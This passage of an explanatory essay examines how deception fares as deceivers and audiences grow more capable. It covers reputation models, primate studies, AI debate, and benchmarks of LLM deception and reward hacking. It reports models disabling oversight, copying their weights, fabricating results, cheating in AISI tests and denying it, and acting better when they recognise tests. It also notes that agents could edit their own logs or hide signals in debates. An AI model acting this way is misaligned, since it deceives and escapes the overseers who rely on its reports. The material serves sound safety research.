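(share it can steal − fee) × business handled > cost of restarting.

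If the agent can steal 50% of what it handles, earns a 5% fee and pays 10 to restart, stealing is more profitable once it handles more than about 22. A newcomer handling 20 has no reason to steal, but a trusted agent handling 100 would gain 35 more by stealing than by staying honest. Future business may still keep the trusted agent honest, but only if rebuilding a reputation is slow or expensive. Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals. In this example, a deposit of 35% of the business handled would remove the immediate temptation, though tying up that money makes honest work less profitable.

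Early evidence from real markets for AI agents is discouraging. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents and their ratings on the Ethereum blockchain, has been in use since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that most registered identities are placeholders rather than working agents, and that people widely use fake identities to manipulate ratings. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues in which filtering out certain reviewers left between 16% and 87% of rated agents with no feedback. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that fraudsters could also evade ratings by using swarms of cloned agents or swapping the model behind an agent. It proposes tying an agent's identity partly to technical and behavioural fingerprints, which would make a reputation harder to abandon, provided the fingerprints survive ordinary updates.

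### Language models that keep track of each other

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested whether language models respond to reputation when their identities persist. Groups of five agents played six well-known games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent made a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then acted. The agents then saw the results and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which they could consult in the next round. They ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick.

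Claude agents broke their word between 0% and 62% of the time, depending on the game, and Llama agents between 10% and 99%. The rates also changed over time in different ways, as these cases from single-model groups show.

| Model and game | Broken announcements in the first round | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
| GPT, paying into a shared fund | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth round |
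| GPT, splitting a restaurant bill | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| GPT, waiting for a volunteer | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth round |

The whole group could see every broken announcement, so *p* was 1 and reputation should have been at its most effective. GPT's agents still kept breaking their announcements in the restaurant game, which suggests that they had little to lose by doing so. Each diner in that game does better by ordering an expensive meal whatever the others order, and an agent that will order one regardless gains nothing from being believed. GPT's agents all ordered expensive meals, earned 2.00 each and gave each other trust scores barely above 1.

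When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four GPT agents, both models announced cheap meals in the first round and ordered expensive ones, breaking their word about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but their payoffs stayed at 2.00. The agents could easily gain a reputation for honesty here because they didn't have to change what they ordered.

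Lying earned more against an agent that took announcements seriously. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round while the Claude agents earned 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. A record of others' broken promises doesn't protect an agent that keeps acting on their new ones. Some broken announcements weren't attempts to exploit others. In all-Llama groups, agents broke 98% of their announcements in the restaurant game, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. The experiment had no comparison groups without trust scores, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in some games was due to reputation.

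In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) found something closer to Sobel's patient enemy. Agents running on GPT-5.1 played 188 games of Avalon, in which a hidden evil minority tries to sabotage missions. In most of the games, the agents kept notes on each other from one game to the next. Over one series of 50 games, Ellawela counted how often the agents praised each player in their notes. In the last 30 games, the two most praised players took part in 46% more missions than the two least praised. All five players were copies of the same model with randomly assigned roles, so much of the difference in their reputations may have been luck.

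Evil players can build trust by letting early missions succeed, which is risky because the good team needs only three successes. When Ellawela gave the model a medium or high reasoning budget, evil players did this in 9 of 12 games. With a low budget, they did it in none of six matching games but in 27 of 76 other games of the same size. Comparing the 75% at the higher budgets with the 36% in those other games is probably fairer. The rate also didn't rise steadily with the budget, since evil players waited in five of six games at the medium setting and four of six at the high one. Still, the results fit the idea that an agent that thinks further ahead is more willing to be honest first and betray later. Decisions also took longer with more reasoning, averaging 7.5 seconds at the low setting and 107 seconds at the high one.

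### When ratings depend on complaints

In most markets the evidence of lying is much noisier. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and the platform's only evidence of lying was customer complaints. Some misled buyers didn't complain, and some satisfied buyers did. A seller's star rating fell when complaints rose above the level the platform allowed, and a lower rating meant fewer sales. The sellers were older models: Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

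Under competitive pressure, the models invented 63% to 80% of the claims they added to their listings, even when instructed to be honest. Losing stars and sales made almost no difference by itself. The models became more honest only when the researchers also gave them a note after their rating fell. The note told them to watch their rating and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them, but didn't mention honesty. If the models kept the lesson in memory, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. Without memory, they started inventing claims again as soon as their rating recovered.

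The threshold calculation assumes that a liar connects its losses to its lies, and these models apparently didn't do so unaided. Even when the connection was explained in every round, the models still invented about half of their added claims, though they often mentioned the connection in their reasoning. A more capable model might make the connection by itself, and reputation would then deter it more effectively.

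Yang and colleagues also assumed that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. In their simulation, a misled customer was about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest rating as about one with the highest. If a good reputation lowers *p* by that much, it has to be worth 4.6 times as much per round to deter the same lie. The platform compensated by punishing highly rated sellers more severely for each complaint. The figure of 4.6 comes from the researchers' assumptions, not from measurements of how real buyers behave.

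In a further test, they told the models to lie only as much as they could while keeping complaints below the level that the platform penalized. The models badly misjudged how much that was. They invented 47% to 77% of their added claims and misled 24% to 35% of buyers, and their ratings collapsed. An agent that calculated perfectly would have misled only about 2% of buyers with the same strategy and kept its full rating. It could have continued indefinitely, because the platform reacted to each round's complaints separately. To catch it, the platform would have had to add up small excesses over many rounds, as the clients do in Cripps and colleagues' theorem.

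## When deceiver and audience both grow more capable

The platform in Yang and colleagues' marketplace never changed its rule for handling complaints, but a real audience can learn. Economists and biologists have modelled what happens when deceivers and their audiences both improve, and AI researchers have tried using one capable system to expose another's lies.

### Why equals cannot fool each other

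*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. Each member has a level of cognitive ability and a set of preferences, which may differ from its material interests. For example, a member might prefer to cooperate even when cheating would earn a higher payoff. The lowest level of ability subtracts nothing from a member's payoff, and each higher level subtracts more. Combinations of ability and preferences that earn more after this subtraction become more common over time.

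When two members with different levels meet, the more able one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then makes its best choice given that false belief. In all other meetings, both sides see each other's preferences and choose accordingly. Two members with the same level can never deceive each other, however high that level is, so ability helps a deceiver only if it exceeds the victim's.

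Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Everyone has the lowest level of ability and cooperates, except with partners whose preferences show that they might defect. A newcomer with greater ability can sometimes trick a member into cooperating and then defect, earning 4 instead of 3. The ability is worth having only if its cost, divided by the chance of deceiving someone, is less than that gain of 1. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of this ratio, across all the levels a newcomer could choose, the effective cost of deception. The table uses invented figures.

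| Level of ability | Cost | Chance of deceiving the lowest level | Cost ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 80% | 1.5 |

The effective cost here is 1.2, so cooperation is safe. If level 3 cost 0.4 instead of 0.6, the effective cost would fall to 0.8 and deceivers would spread.

Heller and Mohlin prove a general version of this for games in which different outcomes always have different payoffs and players have some way to punish a partner. In these games, a population is stable only if everyone takes the actions that produce the highest total payoff and nobody could gain more than the effective cost of deception by deviating. Everyone in a stable population has the lowest level of ability, because greater ability brings no extra payoff when everybody behaves the same way.

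In a stable population, nobody invests in the ability to deceive, but the cost of that ability determines whether cooperation can last. If it costs too little, no population is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle forever between naive cooperation and periods in which people of different abilities exploit each other. An arms race would therefore keep recurring.

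Players with different levels of ability can coexist permanently in some games of pure conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose level 2 always beats level 1 but takes one point off a player's payoff, and 90% of the population has it. A level-2 player wins one point from a tenth of its opponents, breaks even against the rest and loses one point for its ability, averaging −0.9. A level-1 player loses one point to nine-tenths of its opponents and also averages −0.9. If everyone had stayed at level 1, everyone would have averaged 0.

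The result on cooperation holds only if players always see each other's preferences when no one is deceiving them. If they sometimes fail to, cooperation in a game like the one above is never stable, however difficult deception is, presumably because even an unskilled defector can then go unnoticed. In another extension, players can also care about what type of partner they have. A whole population can then remain at a higher level of ability, protected by the difficulty of deceiving players at that level. A more able audience is safer, but it has to keep spending resources to maintain its ability.

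Heller and Mohlin argue that ability is costly because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and because people who learn to deceive have less time to learn other things. Neither reason applies well to AI. Training a model to write better code may also make it better at deception without extra effort, in which case the effective cost of deceiving a fixed audience approaches zero. But the same training could also improve an AI that checks the model's claims, with little extra effort. We can't tell from Heller and Mohlin's model which side would benefit more, because it treats deceiving others and seeing through them as a single ability.

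### When deceivers run out of victims

*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) lets the audience's success at spotting deception vary separately. Its model has three kinds of individual. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others. Open defectors never help anyone and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they conceal this, which lowers their own payoff.

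Suppose an agent gains 1.5 from receiving help and loses 0.5 by giving it, so two cooperators who meet each gain 1. Cooperators also help open defectors by mistake in 20% of meetings. If concealment fools cooperators 80% of the time, a lone deceiver gets help in 84% of its meetings, for an average gain of 1.26. It does better than the cooperators as long as it loses less than 0.26 to concealment. If concealment works only half the time, the deceiver gets help in 60% of its meetings, for an average gain of 0.9, and does worse than the cooperators even if it loses nothing to concealment.

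If concealment keeps working equally well as deceivers spread, they eventually replace all the cooperators and have nobody left to exploit. Open defectors then take over because they spend no resources on concealment.

Deceivers can persist if they become easier to spot as they become more common. This could happen because cooperators get more practice at spotting them. McNally and Jackson try the simplest version, in which a deceiver's chance of going unnoticed equals the share of the population that isn't deceiving. With the payoffs above, their equations give these results.

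| Cost of concealment | Cooperators | Deceivers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 32% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.04 | None | None (open defectors take over) | 0 |

When concealment gets easier, deception becomes more common, but deceivers end up worse off because they meet fewer cooperators and those who remain are more alert. A deceiver gains if it alone becomes more skilled, but deceivers as a group may lose if they all improve.

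Physics Today's *The cost and benefit of deception* (2015) describes simulations by Szolnoki and Perc in which up to 36 million players on a grid could copy more successful neighbours. Deceivers sometimes did better when deception reduced their payoff more, and better detection didn't always increase cooperation. A likely reason is that deceivers beat cooperators, cooperators beat open defectors, and open defectors beat deceivers. Reducing deceivers' payoff helps open defectors, which gives cooperators more rivals they can beat, and the extra cooperators give deceivers more victims.

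Deceivers might also escape an alert audience by deceiving themselves. McNally and Jackson discuss the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that deliberate deception takes mental effort that shows, for instance as nervousness. Someone who believes their own false story has no truth to hold back, so they show fewer signs of deception. Others may also punish them less if they find out, because the false story looks like an honest mistake. By the definition used here, such a person isn't lying, although others still end up believing something false.

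### Brain size and deception in primates

Monkeys and apes mostly deceive members of their own species, so deceiver and audience usually have equally large brains. If brain size is a proxy for capability, comparing species shows what happens to deception as both sides become more capable.

In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Byrne and Corp used records that field researchers had collected over years. After allowing for how long researchers had watched each species, they found more deception in species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of its complex processing. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), Byrne suggests that deceivers need to learn quickly about many individuals, including their family ties and past quarrels.

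The comparison covered only 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. McNally and Jackson later analysed 24 species and included a score from 0 to 3 for how many of three cooperative behaviours each species shows: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Their model suggests that species with more kinds of cooperation should offer more opportunities for deception. They also allowed for how much each species had been studied and how closely the species are related.

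| Predictor of deception | Wild animals only | Wild and captive animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation score | 0.96 (*p* = 0.010) | 0.72 (*p* = 0.005) |
| Neocortex relative to the rest of the brain | 0.83 (*p* = 0.20) | −0.04 (*p* = 0.93) |

(Here *p* is the usual measure of statistical significance, not the chance of detection. The two predictors use different scales, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable.)

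Cooperation predicted deception in both datasets, and the neocortex no longer had a significant effect. With 24 species, this result doesn't show that brain size is irrelevant. In the data from the wild, the estimate for the neocortex was positive but very uncertain, and large brains may be part of the reason some species cooperate more.

Results of this kind also depend heavily on which other variables researchers include. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tried every combination of six common explanations for brain size in 40 primate species, controlling for body size each time. The size of female groups significantly predicted neocortex size in all 32 combinations that included it, but total brain size in only four. Life span predicted total brain size in 26 combinations and neocortex size in six. Wartel and colleagues didn't analyse deception, but Byrne and Corp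 had fewer than half as many species and faced many of the same choices.

The deception records are mostly anecdotes, as McNally and Jackson acknowledge. Observers may more readily interpret a chimpanzee's behaviour as deception than a lemur's, which would make deception appear linked to brain size even if it weren't. At most, the data suggest that deception doesn't disappear when deceiver and audience both become more capable. They don't show how much effort deception takes or how often it fails.

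### Setting one capable system against another

People who supervise AI may not be able to become as capable as the systems they question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving them an ally as capable as those systems. Two AIs, each rewarded for winning, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The judge may be far less capable than both AIs, but an AI that lies faces an opponent that is about as capable as it is and tries to expose the lie.

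The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but mathematics provides examples where it does. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below about a billion. Bob asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If they add up to Alice's total, at least one must be false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. They repeat this with that half, and after about 30 rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

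Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with limited computation, who can normally check only answers that come with a short proof, can settle any question in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In theory, a liar gains nothing from being much more capable than the judge, as long as the opposing debater is as capable as the liar.

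They also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and a weak image classifier acted as judge. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns showing the judge a pixel. The programs couldn't lie about the pixels, but they could choose misleading ones. The table shows how often the judge picked the correct digit.

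| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar must stick to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped the judge much more when the liar had to commit to a single false answer at the start. Without that commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could adapt to the pixels already shown. As in longer deceptions, a false story is much harder to defend when the liar can't revise it. The result is weaker evidence about debates in ordinary language, where debaters can make false statements and the judge may not know which facts are settled.

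### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob can always tell which half of the range contains the false count. This may not be possible with real arguments. Suppose a liar presents a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion, in which every step looks plausible. The opponent knows that some step must be wrong because the conclusion is false, but can't tell which. If the judge can check only one step, a random guess finds the error 0.1% of the time. The liar doesn't need to know where the error is either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

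This is probably the most serious objection to debate, because making the opponent as capable as the liar doesn't resolve it. Greater capability might even make the problem worse if both sides can construct longer arguments more easily than they can find errors in them.

One response is to limit how much computation an honest debater needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a protocol for this called doubly-efficient debate, taken from earlier work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater goes through a long computation and states how likely each result is. The opponent can stop at any step and challenge the estimate. The judge then checks only that step, consulting human judgement if necessary. If the original claim is true, an honest debater can win at least two-thirds of the time against any opponent.

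The protocol makes two demanding assumptions, that the debaters can work through the steps themselves and that small errors in individual steps don't change the final answer much. The formula for the number of checks is also far from practical. If an error in a step can change the answer by no more than its own size, the formula calls for between 20 and 30 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. Mathematicians often choose such constants to make a proof easy, so a working system might need far fewer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later prover-estimator debate (2025) deals with obfuscated arguments more directly, but it also assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of the steps.

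Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can leave room for deception. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater's estimates only have to be accurate to within some margin. A debater can therefore shift them slightly up or down to convey information unrelated to the question, and the total grows with the number of rounds. Debaters can also choose which true claims to make and how to frame them. Holland and colleagues propose checking for estimates that keep erring in the same direction, which makes this kind of signaling harder but gives the judge more work. They measure how much extra information gets through but not whether it misleads anyone.

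### Do better debaters help the judge?

The judge is another weak point. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a sound argument because it conflicts with what they already believe, and a liar who knows this could choose lies the judge wants to hear. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer on questions such as which of two immigration policies is better. Unlike a debate over a count of primes, such a debate may never come down to a fact the judge can check.

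Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cites earlier studies in which one or two turns of debate did not significantly help people answer reading-comprehension questions about texts they hadn't read. Its own debates were longer, judges could ask questions, and debaters quoted from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single expert who might be defending the wrong answer. With more skilled speakers, judges did better in debates but worse with a single expert.

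One would expect that pattern if the capability gap matters more than the level of capability. An expert with no opponent gains a larger advantage over the judge by becoming more skilled, while two debaters who both become more skilled can still counter each other. However, the more skilled speakers were people and the less skilled ones were 2023 language models, so something other than skill could explain the difference.

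*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. This is some evidence that lying puts a debater at a disadvantage. But a model arguing sincerely for a mistaken belief would have the same advantage as one arguing for a true belief.

None of these experiments involved debaters far more capable than a human judge. Researchers usually simulate this by hiding information from the judge or using a weaker language model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a weak model may reason too poorly to follow the debate, and that the gap between it and the debaters may not resemble the gap between people and superhuman AI. Hiding information avoids the first problem, but it tests the effect of a gap in knowledge rather than in reasoning ability.

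### Cheap checking and control of the records

Debaters need someone to question them, but AI could also expose lies by comparing records that people and organizations already leave behind. *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance*, an online essay, argues that this will make sustained deception harder for everyone. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's about linked facts, but here the links are stored, so a false story has to fit the data from phones, doorbell cameras and other sources for as long as anyone keeps that data. AI makes the comparison easy, so lies that nobody would once have bothered to check become risky.

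Suppose a false alibi has an independent 10% chance of conflicting with each record someone checks. It has a 59% chance of surviving a check of five records, but only about a 0.5% chance of surviving a check of 50. AI can also help the liar fabricate records, but a fabricated photograph has to match the weather, the shadows and everyone else's photographs, while the checker only needs to find one mismatch.

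When records are stored, a liar also has to fool future audiences. A lie that today's software can't detect may still be in the archive when better software arrives. The liar therefore has to outmatch the best analyst who will examine the records while they still matter, and may not be able to improve the lie in the meantime. A short deception, such as a fraud that ends once the money is abroad, largely avoids this problem.

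The essay makes two assumptions. One is that checking a claim takes far fewer resources than fabricating a consistent falsehood, which will be true of some subjects sooner than others. The other, which the essay calls much more critical, is that no single party controls the sensors, the data and the AI that analyses them.

Anyone who controls the records can avoid most of the risk of being caught. If the liar with the false alibi can alter or withhold 45 of the 50 records, only five remain, and the lie's chance of surviving goes back up to 59%. Making records easy to analyze could therefore make lying much harder for ordinary people but hardly any harder for a government or company that owns the archive. It could even help the owner, since people who trust the system may stop looking for other evidence. The essay accepts that a monopolist could keep up falsehoods almost indefinitely, limited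 mainly by rivals and by the harm it suffers from basing its own decisions on false information.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent whose developers rely on its logs. If the agent can edit the logs, or if the model reviewing them shares the agent's aims, more logging adds little to the risk of detection.

According to the essay, deceivers are likely to adapt even when independent records exist, by controlling what people pay attention to. They can emphasize some true facts and bury others, so a consistency check would find nothing wrong. An audience with far more information than it has time to read may be easy to mislead, unless its own AI is good at detecting what has been left out.

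## Deception rates in more and less capable models

Researchers can count how often language models deceive when it would help them. The rates measured so far don't rise steadily with capability, although the survey *AI Deception* argues that the risk of strategic deception grows exponentially as models become more capable, and that developers can't remove it without damaging a model's intelligence. The measured rates also depend on so many other factors that it is hard to infer from them how demanding deception is for a model.

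### How the tests work

Researchers test for strategic deception by giving a model a reason and an opportunity to mislead someone. They also need a way to check what the model knew.

In one task from *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent must download an aircraft's inspection records and report on their status. The download fails, and the agent sees the error message. The recipient of the report can't see the agent's files or logs. An honest agent reports the failure, but an agent misleads the recipient if it claims to have the records or gives the location of a file that doesn't exist.

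In that test, the researchers know what the agent knew because they supplied the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) usually determines what a model believes by asking it a neutral question, then puts it under pressure to say something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of example in MASK, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and tests of whether a model sticks to a falsehood it told earlier.

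Other tests check for cheating, also called reward hacking, in which a model breaks the rules of a task or exploits a flaw in the scoring. Cheating is deception only if it leaves someone believing that the model did the work properly. It often does, because a model that cheats without saying so usually leaves that impression.

### What a rate can reveal about cost

Suppose an agent deceives whenever the gain outweighs the expected downsides plus any reluctance it learned in training. It will deceive more often if deceiving gets easier, if the test offers a bigger gain, or if training leaves it less reluctant. Models of different capability usually differ in several of these ways at once, so the effect of easier deception is clearer when researchers keep the model and the task the same and change only how hard it is to deceive without being caught.

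*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents that could take shortcuts in multi-step tasks, for example by skipping a verification step. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models' capability stayed the same, and the agents succeeded at the tasks as often as before. Some of the changes, however, may have made cheating impossible instead of merely harder.

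Deception rates can also change a lot for reasons that have little to do with cost. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% after they saw a teammate's accepted cheat. An accepted cheat shows that cheating works, so part of this increase could be a sensible response to a lower risk. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

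*From Hallucination to Scheming* cites research in which models behaved better when they recognised a test, and this effect was stronger in larger models. Tests could therefore rank a more deceptive model as more honest. Suppose a strong model would deceive in 30% of real cases but recognises nine out of ten tests and is honest in all of those. Its measured rate would be 3%. A weaker model that deceives in 10% of cases and never recognises a test would have a measured rate of 10%.

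### Results from 2024 and 2025

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, reports an early and much-cited test. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, frontier models tried to disable oversight and copy what they took to be their own parameters to an outside server, then concealed this when developers questioned them.

MASK gave the clearest early evidence that more capable models might be less honest. None of the models in its main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computation got more facts right when asked neutrally, but they were less honest under pressure, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between computation and honesty. This correlation may partly reflect obedience, because better models are also better at doing what a prompt calls for, and many of MASK's prompts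 call for a lie.

Later work has made both results look less general. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed seven studies of strategic deception. It rated the evidence as weakly plausible in four and speculative in two. It treated the seventh as weak evidence against strategic deception, because the models in that study mostly failed to deceive consistently. The review credits Meinke and colleagues with carefully considering alternative explanations, though they accept that the models may have been copying familiar patterns of text instead of reasoning strategically. Its main criticism is that most of the studies told or strongly guided the models to pursue a goal that called for deception, and rates measured this way depend heavily on the prompt.

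### When honest work fails

In *LH-Deception*, one language model plays a consultant who must complete 14 linked tasks for a start-up. Another plays a supervisor who can return each piece of work up to twice. Before about half of the tasks, an unexpected event adds pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money. A third model then reads the whole record and marks the rounds in which the consultant deceived the supervisor.

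The deception rates of the 11 models ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Models that needed more rounds to finish deceived more often, with a correlation of 0.72. This correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that a given model deceives more the longer an interaction lasts. According to the study, less capable models need more attempts to satisfy the supervisor and turn to deception when honest attempts fail. Deception could also make interactions longer, because the supervisor is instructed to reject work in which it discovers serious deception.

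There is some evidence of escalation within single interactions, though it comes from selected examples. Some models drifted slightly from their instructions, then invented information a round or two later. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its documents properly. The model claimed it had absorbed the requirement but kept citing them wrongly.

The study also recorded how much the supervisor trusted each model, on a scale from −1 to 1. Few other tests measure how much trust a model loses by deceiving.

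| Model | Deception rate | Supervisor's trust | Supervisor's satisfaction with the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 | −0.18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 | 0.31 |

Across all 11 models, those that deceived more tended to have less of the supervisor's trust, but the amount of trust lost varied. o3 deceived about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and still ended up with more trust. gpt-oss-120b deceived more often than GPT-4o and lost much less trust. In both pairs, the supervisor also preferred the work of the model that kept more trust. Good work may make a supervisor more forgiving, or models that do better work may also tell lies that are harder to notice. Under either explanation, a more capable model would lose less trust for each deception.

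*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* looks for deception where the prompt offers no reason for it. Each question lists who can contact whom and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. In some questions a link is missing, so the answer is no. If a model wrongly says yes, it then gets a shorter question about the same gap. The paper treats a correct answer as a sign that the model knew about the gap and misrepresented it.

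Three of the stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to contradict themselves in this way when the chain reached 20 people, while the weaker phi-4 began at five. Newer and larger models generally scored better, with exceptions such as GPT-4.1, which showed more of what the study calls deceptive intention than the older GPT-4o.

It is doubtful that these contradictions are lies. A model could also contradict itself because it is guessing, so the study adds a second score that measures whether the model leans towards one answer. It treats high scores on both as strong evidence of deception. But a model that loses track of long chains and then tends to guess "yes" would also score high on both. Suppose it says yes to 90% of the long unbroken chains and 80% of the long broken ones, and gets 95% of the short questions right. It would contradict itself on about 76% of the broken chains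 and show a strong preference for "yes", without saying anything it believed false at the time. The difference between 20 people and five may simply reflect the chain length at which each model's reasoning starts to fail.

As models improve, they will deceive less on any fixed set of tasks, even if deceiving gets no harder for them, because a model that can do a task honestly has nothing to cover up. Harder tasks can make them deceive again. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution.

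### What inducements change

Xu and colleagues wrote 1,532 tasks in pairs. The two versions of a task differ in one passage, which in the induced version adds a threat, a reward, an opportunity to go unnoticed or a conflict between goals. The tasks involve using tools, writing code or managing a long project while the facts change. The table shows deception rates for six of the nine models, first in the neutral version and then in the induced one.

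| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5% → 27% | 2% → 11% | 33% → 94% |
| Average of all nine | 10% → 51% | 10% → 37% | 31% → 87% |

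Xu and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on an existing benchmark for similar work. More capable models generally deceived less under inducement in tool use, but they deceived slightly more in coding. In the long tasks, five of the nine models deceived at least 94% of the time, which left little room for capability to make a difference.

With only nine models from a few companies, a single company can create a trend. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had by far the highest induced rates in coding, at 68% and 64%, and their rates were similar in every type of task despite their different capability scores. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about equally on the benchmark for long work, but one deceived in 94% of the long tasks and the other in 48%. How a company trains its models seems to matter at least as much as how capable they are.

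Some of the inducements come close to instructions. In the induced version of the aircraft task, the prompt says that users can't review the files and tells the agent to "just return the download location". An agent that invents a location misleads the recipient, but it may be trying to obey a careless order more than pursuing an aim of its own.

Stronger inducements don't always produce more deception. With one inducement, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of the tool-use tasks and openly refused 24.2%. With all four inducements, it deceived in 19.3% and refused 57.0%. Similarly, in *LH-Deception*, GPT-4o's deception rate rose from 46% under low pressure to 65% under high pressure, then fell to 51% (uncertain by about 14 points) under critical pressure, where the model began reminding itself to be honest. Xu and colleagues think that combining inducements makes the invitation to deceive so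 obvious that it triggers the model's safety training. If they are right, a well-trained model will look more honest on a crude test than on a subtle one.

Xu and colleagues also found the lowest induced deception rate, 37%, in software engineering, where running the code can expose a false claim. In medicine and the life sciences, where someone would have to piece the evidence together, the rate was 74%. We would expect this if models responded to the risk of getting caught. However, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 deceived much more in coding than in tool use, so that risk can't be the whole explanation.

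### Cheating without encouragement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, in which models search for a hidden string of characters within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, though none was prompted to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model.

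| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough that they could be due to chance. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suggests that training details affect this behaviour more than capability does.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. The same model could admit its attempts to cheat in some cases and not in others, and the models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, in which case their denials weren't lies. In many cases the models' written reasoning didn't mention the cheating. For a model that knows it broke the rules, leaving the cheating out of its reasoning and denying it in one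 sentence takes almost no effort.

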